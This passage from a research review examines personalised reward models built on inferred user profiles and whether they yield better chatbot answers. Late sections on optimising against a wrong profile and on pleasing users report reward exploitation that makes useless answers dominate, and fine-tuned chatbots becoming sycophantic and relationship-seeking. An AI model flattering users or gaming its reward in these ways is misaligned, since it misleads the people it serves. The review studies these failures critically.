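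The evidence is weak, however, because the test was small and had no error bars. The model's accuracy without user information was also 6 points higher than in the main PRISM experiment, so the sample was probably easier. The inferred profiles may also have helped partly by describing what most users like.

### Giving the model another user's profile

We can test how much of a profile's benefit depends on the individual by replacing it with someone else's and measuring the change in accuracy. The result is easiest to interpret with four versions of the test, as in this invented example.

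| Profile given to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| A random user's | 57% |
| A similar user's | 60% |
| The user's own | 61% |

The user's own profile improves the judge's accuracy by 6 points. A random user's profile improves it by 2, perhaps because it describes what people generally like. A similar user's profile improves it by 5, and the extra 3 points come from interests or preferences that the two users share. Only the remaining point depends on having this user's profile rather than a similar person's.

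Comparing the user's own profile only with a random one can overstate its benefit, because a stranger's profile can mislead the judge. If accuracy were 55% with no profile, 60% with the user's own and 50% with a stranger's, the 10-point difference between the two profiles would be twice the 5-point gain over no profile.

Random users also differ in the subjects they discuss. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) makes this criticism of tests on systems that compress a user's history into lists of numbers, and it applies equally to written profiles. If Petra often asks about the law and a random user asks about football, replacing her profile with that user's changes the subject as well as the preferences. According to the paper, when researchers gave a model relevant texts from other users on LaMP, a set of personalisation tasks, the texts helped on two tasks and hurt on four.

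*Less Is Personal* (2026) describes a more careful replacement. The researchers built a profile from selected records in a user's history, then replaced one with another user's record that had similar content and was similarly relevant to the new request. They also tried replacements from random users and swapped whole profiles. They measured how well the replacements matched the originals, but caution that even this comparison doesn't isolate the causal effect of the user's identity.

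Replacing a profile can also change other parts of the system. *PRIME* (2025) used data from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, and represented each user with a written summary and a set of model weights trained for that user. Replacing both with those of other users, from the most similar to dissimilar ones, lowered every accuracy measure. This shows that the system used information about the user, but the information could have come from the weights instead of the summary. *PRIME* also judged similarity by users' posts, so "similar" users discussed similar subjects but didn't necessarily have similar preferences.

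*UXBench Pro* (2026) tests more directly how seeing a profile affects an evaluator's decisions. An evaluator who couldn't see the user's profile preferred answers written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. The figure fell to 54.8% when the evaluator saw the true profile, a shift of 7.7 points. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of the shift, so about 4.4 points depended on having the right profile and the other 3.3 didn't. The right profile accounted for 66% of the shift for expressive users but only 34% for silent ones. The experiment didn't test whether the users would have agreed with the evaluator's decisions.

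### P-GenRM with only similar users

Zhang and colleagues ran part of this test with P-GenRM, which can score answers using the histories of similar users. One version used eight similar users and left out the user's own evaluations. The table gives accuracy in percent for 8-billion-parameter models.

| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation from the user's own history | 72.7 | 65.3 |
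| Eight evaluations from the user's own history | 73.6 | 65.8 |
| Eight similar users' histories only | 66.9 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no user information | 67.2 | 63.3 |

P-GenRM scored 5.8 points higher on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 higher on PRISM with a single evaluation based on the user's own history than with evaluations based on similar users. Comparing eight evaluations of each kind is fairer, because averaging reduces noise, and it gives differences of 6.7 and 8.1 points. The PRISM difference is much larger than the variation between runs. This is good evidence that P-GenRM uses something in the user's history that similar users don't share.

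Some of the difference may come from similar users' preferences misleading the model. On PRISM, P-GenRM given only similar users' preferences scored 5.6 points lower than the reward model with no user information. To measure how much the user's own history helps, we would need to compare P-GenRM given that history with the same model given no history.

The user's own history may also contain information about the current conversation. PRISM users had only a few conversations each, so a past comparison may come from an earlier turn of the conversation that P-GenRM is now scoring. That comparison could help predict the user's current choice even if it revealed no lasting preference.

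Zhang and colleagues used the written preference descriptions to find similar users, so the result is also evidence about the descriptions. If people with similar descriptions made similar choices, one person's history should have been a good substitute for another's. It was a poor one, so the descriptions probably leave out much of what distinguishes one user's choices from another's. Alternatively, the method may have measured the similarity of the descriptions poorly.

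### Linking each statement to evidence

Most profile-writing methods reward predictions without checking whether each statement has any support in the history. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, reward that support directly. They worked with records of searches, clicks and purchases instead of comparisons between answers. The main dataset came from a large Korean online service. The method has three steps:

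1. A language model summarises each day's activity as a list of short notes about what the user was trying to do, such as checking a tennis result.
2. A second model groups the notes from several weeks and writes a short profile for each group, together with a list of the notes that support it.
3. Training makes the second model more likely to write profiles that score well on three main measures. Cohesion is how similar the notes in a group are, alignment is how many of them support the profile, and truthfulness is whether the notes support everything the profile contains.

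A language-model judge scores alignment and truthfulness from 0 to 1. Half of the truthfulness score comes from the profile's title and half from the average score of its descriptions. Smaller rewards encourage groups of a reasonable size and discourage ignoring too many notes.

In the printed examples, the model called one user a "practical homemaker and household manager" who plans meals and travel for the family before training. After training, it wrote "household shopper with frequent Costco use". The first title is a guess at the person's role in life, while the second is closer to what the person did.

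On the Korean data, the trained model's truthfulness was 0.893, compared with 0.725 for GPT-5.1 and 0.769 for Claude 4.5. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to score these tests because a different model had served as the judge in training. They also used each profile to rank about 44,000 documents and checked whether the top 100 included one the user opened in the following week. Leaving out one reward at a time had these effects:

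| Training | Truthfulness | Success in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | 0.893 | 73.7% |
| No alignment reward | 0.876 | 72.4% |
| No cohesion reward | 0.861 | 68.8% |
| No truthfulness reward | 0.840 | 72.6% |

Without the truthfulness reward, profiles contained more unsupported material, but success in the top 100 fell by only 1.1 points. With 300 test users, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect unsupported statements, because a profile that correctly mentions tennis can lead to the right documents even if it also includes a made-up family.

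For the "truthfulness" score, the judge checks whether a profile fits the history, not whether it is true of the person. All six of Petra's choices support "likes short answers", so this statement could get a perfect score even though she cares only about plain words. A list of supporting evidence would still help her find the mistake, because she could see that every short answer was also the plainer one.

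### Invented details

A statement can lack support and still be true, so we need to check support and truth separately. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a way to do this with users whose real attributes the researchers know. A language-model judge extracts each claim about the user and sorts it into one of four groups: grounded in the evidence, reasonably inferred, based on a stereotype, or fabricated. It then compares each one with the user's real attributes.

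Suppose a profile inferred from six comparisons describes Petra as a woman in her thirties with a busy job who prefers plain words. Her choices support the preference for plain words. The busy job is a guess based on the short answers she chose, and nothing in the comparisons reveals her age. If she is 34, the claim about her age is true but unsupported, and a model that invents ages will usually be wrong about other people.

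The judge's instructions also warn against treating the task as evidence about the user. A dating profile normally mentions what kind of relationship someone wants, but a model writing one shouldn't invent the answer. The same problem can arise when researchers ask for a "persona", because fictional personas usually have names, ages and jobs. One example in Ryan and colleagues' tuned instructions for the 8-billion-parameter Llama begins with "Alex", a 30-year-old, and goes on to suggest suitable careers.

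Invented details in a profile can affect a reward model's scores. A reward model given the detail "30-year-old" may score an answer with informal language higher because it associates this style with younger people. Asking the profile writer to describe only preferences between answers, and to cite a comparison for each one, would make such details less likely.

### Asking users about their own profiles

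Users know things about themselves that no history contains, so their opinions of a profile are valuable evidence. Ryan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues worked with existing datasets and couldn't show participants their profiles. Sorensen and colleagues also leave to future work how well people feel their profiles represent them. The available studies of such opinions come from related uses of profiles.

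For *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), researchers surveyed thousands of US users of a video platform. They grouped each person's recently watched videos by subject and had a language model name the interest behind each group. Over 80% of respondents said the name summarised the videos "very closely" or "extremely closely", and 71% said they were strongly interested in watching more on the subject. In a second survey, 57% preferred the language model's descriptions to topics from an existing database, and another 20% considered the two equally good.

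These results are encouraging, but the accuracy question was about the videos, not the person. Someone who watched ten videos about repairing a sink can agree that "home plumbing" describes those videos well without having a lasting interest in plumbing. Answers to the question about watching more videos are better evidence of a real interest, though people may also say yes to subjects they have never watched. Including some interests from other people's histories would show how often this happens.

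*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) describes a system that infers how people communicate from their workplace data. Participants generally found their profiles meaningful and insightful, and one considered the assessment of their personality better than their own. We would expect people to react this way to an accurate profile, but also to a flattering one that suited almost anyone.

Two participants had profiles that described them as "structured", although they considered themselves naturally unstructured. They realised that the profiles reflected their habit of polishing messages before sending them. The description fit their behaviour at work but not their view of themselves. A profile that recorded only this habit might be enough for a reward model for work emails, but a reward model for casual conversations could make worse predictions if the profile said that the person always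 liked structure.

The same researchers also asked participants to rank three replies to workplace situations without telling them how the system had produced each one. Replies based on the participant's profile came first in 42.5% of 600 evaluations, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. This is better evidence than participants' praise for their profiles, since they couldn't favour a reply just because they liked the profile. But replies based on a colleague's profile might have done equally well.

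A user may also reject a statement because it is unwelcome rather than false, so deleting "worries about money" from a profile doesn't show that the statement was false. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) had 18 regular ChatGPT users evaluate personal inferences from their own conversation histories, and asked how they felt about the inferences and who should have access to them.

A user's agreement with a statement also doesn't prove that it is right. In Wu's experiment, most annotators didn't notice that the researcher had swapped their chosen answer for the rejected one. They might accept a false explanation of a choice they really made just as readily.

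A stronger test would show users their own profile and that of someone who had asked about similar subjects, without saying which was which. If users picked their own much more than half the time, the profiles would contain something personal. Asking about each statement separately would show which parts they recognised. Users could also correct their profiles, and researchers could test each correction on new comparisons. For example, if a user replaced "likes short answers" with "likes plain words", a few choices between long, plain answers and short, technical ones would show whether the correction was right.

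## Do profile-conditioned rewards lead to better answers for the user?

Petra benefits from a reward model only if a chatbot uses its scores to give her better answers. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers to her question, the reward model uses her profile to score each one, and she sees the highest-scoring one. In reward-guided decoding, the reward model influences each word the chatbot chooses. In training, a developer adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

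A chatbot can also use the profile directly in its prompt, without any reward model. Better answers from this method show that the profile is useful, but not that conditioning a reward model on it helps.

### Why a good ranker can pick a bad answer

Suppose 5% of the chatbot's drafts about black holes are uselessly short, such as "A dead star." Petra's profile is "likes short answers", so the reward model scores these drafts highest, but it ranks all the others correctly. It gets about 90% of random pairs right, because it fails only when exactly one of the two drafts is useless. But it picks a useless draft whenever there is at least one to choose from, and the chance of that is 56% with 16 drafts and 96% with 64.

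Another reward model might score the useless drafts lowest and guess among the rest. It would get only 55% of pairs right, but would almost never pick a useless draft when choosing from 16. Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas best-of-N sampling depends on which answers get the highest scores.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a similar gap in simulated experiments. More accurate reward models led to only slightly better chatbots on the whole, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different chatbots.

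### From benchmark score to generated answers

*Personalized RewardBench* tested whether accuracy on its benchmark predicted the quality of generated answers. The paper used six conventional reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a half-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot, then to train the same chatbot with PPO. A larger Qwen model scored the results from 0 to 1 against each user's criteria. The table gives averages over the three subjects.

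| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | After PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model produced the best answers with both best-of-16 and PPO, but the least accurate one, InternLM2 1.8B, came second each time. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Without InternLM2 1.8B, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers call their benchmark a faithful predictor, but six reward models are too few to support this.

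They also report that the Qwen judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. However, one answer in each pair was deliberately written to avoid the criteria, so these pairs are easier to judge than 16 drafts from one chatbot. The people who asked the questions did not judge the answers, and none of the six reward models was given a profile.

### Guiding generation word by word

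Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, argue that training a chatbot for each user costs too much and that best-of-N sampling is too slow. They therefore studied guided decoding, which picks the next word (or part of a word) v with the highest value of:

log P(v | text so far) + λ × r(text so far plus v | user)

P is the chatbot's own probability, r is the personalised reward and λ sets the reward's influence. Suppose the chatbot gives "horizon" a probability of 30% and "edge" 20%, with logarithms of −1.20 and −1.61. If λ is 1, adding their rewards for Petra, 0.2 and 1.0, gives totals of −1.00 and −0.61, so the chatbot writes "edge".

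Rezk and colleagues measure whether a reward suits this process by adding up these values over every word in each of two recorded answers. Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer the user chose gets the higher total. The table shows some of their results for TL;DR, the dataset of choices between summaries, with a 1.7-billion-parameter chatbot. MPU trains a small network for each user.

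| Reward | Pairwise accuracy of the reward model | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Shared by all users | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| None | – | 64.6% |

LoRe clearly helped, but the other three rewards made the chatbot rank summaries worse than it did without them. Rezk and colleagues compared the two measures with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if they rank the methods in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. τ was 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, depending on the chatbot. Even at 0.31, the measures would rank only about 65% of pairs of methods in the same order.

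These correlations are imprecise because they come from only about eight methods. The PRISM results also use only one test comparison from each of 139 people, which gives a margin of about ±8 points. VPL overtakes the shared reward model only with the two smaller chatbots, and by at most 2 points, although Rezk and colleagues describe this as a complete reversal.

Part of the problem may be that most reward models learn from complete answers, while guided decoding applies them to unfinished sentences. It's hard to tell from "A black hole is" whether Petra will like the answer. Rezk and colleagues found similar gaps with GenARM, a reward model designed to score individual words. But in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a related decoding method failed to improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama with either of two general reward models, and the researchers blame the method.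 A reward model that fails at guiding words might still work well for picking among complete drafts.

### Comparing generated text with what users wrote

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing answers. To test new text, Rezk and colleagues had chatbots write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the two titles share, on a scale from 0 to 100. These results are for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. LoRe-Alt is LoRe with a different training schedule.

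| Help given to the chatbot | Pairwise accuracy of the reward model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe-Alt | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The shared reward model and LoRe differed by 19 points in accuracy but led to equally good titles. Across all the methods, the correlation between accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative. Putting past examples in the prompt worked better than using any reward for this chatbot and the 3-billion-parameter one, but not for the smallest.

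The experiment also shows why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate text it helped produce. GenARM gave 99.8% of the titles it had guided higher scores than the chatbot's ordinary titles, although the guided titles had a slightly lower average ROUGE-1.

These results are a reason for caution about numerical rewards, but we can't infer from them how written profiles would perform. The reward models had only half a billion parameters and may have been too weak to help a much larger chatbot. The titles may also be a poor measure of taste, because the rejected title in each pair came from a different paper on a similar subject. A reward model could therefore recognise the right title from the abstract alone, as the shared model's 85% suggests. Researchers wrote the reference titles, but nobody asked them which generated title they preferred.

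### PLUS and its 72% win rate

Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o a PLUS profile in its prompt and compared the resulting answers with its ordinary ones. The personalised answers won 72% of comparisons with GPT-4o and 69% with GPT-4.1. The prompts came from PRISM participants who weren't in the training data. The main text describes two prompts from each of 308 people, or 616 in total, but an appendix gives the total as 906.

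These answers were judged by a reward model, not by the participants. The model received participants' survey ratings of how much they valued attributes such as creativity, factuality and safety. When Nam and colleagues tested a reward model with this information, it correctly predicted 62.6% of known participants' real choices, compared with 59.8% for one without user information. For new participants, the survey ratings gave no advantage. It is therefore doubtful that the judge could predict which answer a particular person would prefer.

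The win rate is too far from 50% to be chance, but the judge might favour detailed, balanced answers for almost everyone, and many PLUS profiles include a preference for such answers. Giving GPT-4o another participant's profile would test this. The reward model trained with PLUS was not used to choose or guide the answers, so the result is only about using the profile as an instruction.

### Training a chatbot with P-GenRM

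Zhang and colleagues used a personalised reward model, P-GenRM, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot on Chatbot Arena data in two ways. With GRPO, P-GenRM scored the chatbot's answers based on the user's past comparisons, and those scores were the rewards. With DPO, P-GenRM labelled which answer in each pair was better, and the chatbot learned from those labels.

Each chatbot then read a user's past preferences and wrote new answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers suited the user.

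| Chatbot | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, original | 3.16 |
| Llama 8B, trained with DPO | 3.32 |
| Llama 8B, trained with GRPO | 3.35 |

The trained chatbots scored higher than one almost nine times their size, and the gap is much larger than the variation over five runs. This is the most direct evidence that a reward based on an inferred description of the user can improve a chatbot, at least as judged by other language models. But no users rated the answers, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with an unpersonalised reward for comparison, so P-GenRM may have taught the chatbots to write in a way that language models rate highly for any user.

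### Optimising against a wrong profile

An error that rarely affects comparisons between existing answers can become common after training. Best-of-N sampling can only choose among drafts that the chatbot already writes, whereas training can make rare drafts frequent. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. If the penalty has weight β, the best attainable result gives each answer a probability proportional to:

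original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose 5% of the chatbot's drafts for Petra are useless few-word answers that score 3, and the rest are useful and score 2. With a penalty weight of β = 1, training raises the share of useless answers to 12.5%. With β = 0.2, the share reaches 89%, and without a penalty the chatbot always writes useless answers. Training thus amplifies a preference that the profile already exaggerates and that Petra may not have.

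In *Personalized RewardBench*, training with the penalty's weight set to zero and InternLM2 20B as the reward model lowered the chatbot's score on arts questions from 0.123 to 0.007. Picking the best of 16 answers with the same reward model raised the score to 0.150. The experiment used no profile, but a mistaken one would give training another error to exploit.

Even without any training, a model can also overuse a profile and give awkward answers. In one example from Nam and colleagues, about the appeal of cats, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 links a cat's autonomy to the user's "appreciation for independence". Another answer, about cutting welfare benefits, explicitly takes into account the importance the user places on safety. Nam and colleagues present these as successful personalisation, but a user who only wanted safe advice may not want every answer to mention that preference. However, a profile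 favouring practical suggestions over lengthy explanations shortened one answer from 166 words to 56, which is probably what the user wanted.

### Pleasing users or informing them

A correct profile can also lead to bad advice. If someone dislikes being contradicted and asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, a reward model that accurately predicts their approval may score praise above criticism. To prevent this, a developer could score factual accuracy without the profile and reject inaccurate drafts before considering personal taste.

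In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had real users judge chatbots personalised to them, without knowing which was which. They fine-tuned one Llama chatbot on all participants' past choices and another with a learned embedding for each participant. Participants preferred these two chatbots to the ordinary chatbot and to chatbots with a written description of the user in the prompt. But the version with individual embeddings was only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's choices.

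Fine-tuning also made the chatbots more sycophantic, more verbose and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short tests, though the traits may be harmful in the long run. Training on pooled choices had the same effects, so they don't depend on a profile. User ratings alone are therefore not enough to show that a personalised answer is better for the user.

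### Letting users edit the profile

If Petra can read her profile, she can remove an exaggerated preference before the chatbot acts on it. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit PLUS profiles, but didn't test this. The best evidence that such edits can work comes from recommender systems. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that shows people on Instagram and Facebook the interests it has inferred and lets them add or remove some. In a review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate. The system stores edits separately from its own inferences, so a later update can't silently undo a correction.

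Guo and colleagues tested whether adding an interest changed what people saw. They randomly assigned Instagram users to versions of the system with more and more parts removed, then measured the share of new interests for which a matching video appeared the same day.

| Part removed | Fall in the share of new interests with a matching video |
|---|---|
| Higher ranking for videos that match the new interest | 8.7 points |
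| Places reserved for them near the top | 11.1 points |
| A search for additional matching videos | 13.7 points |

The sizes of these effects depend on the order of removal, and the system's own model classified which videos matched. Still, the experiment shows that an edit has more effect when the rest of the system is built to act on it. The loss from removing the search is especially relevant to best-of-N sampling. If Petra changes her profile to "likes plain words, at any length" but every draft is short and technical, the reward model has no suitable answer to pick, so the chatbot also needs the corrected profile as input when it writes the drafts.

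Adding "painting" to a list of interests is also simpler than correcting a preference about how a chatbot should answer. We can check whether a video is about painting, but only Petra can tell us whether an answer is plain enough for her. Guo and colleagues measured whether matching videos appeared, which doesn't show that people were happier with their recommendations.

People seem to want this kind of control. Participants in PRISM-X viewed personalisation more favourably when it used preferences they gave explicitly than when it inferred preferences from their chats or demographics. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three people saw profiles of how they liked a system to ask for their input. All three broadly agreed with their profiles and preferred adjusting six general sliders to choosing individual techniques from a checklist. Sliders are quick to use but only cover preferences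 that a designer has thought of, while Petra can write any correction in a text profile.
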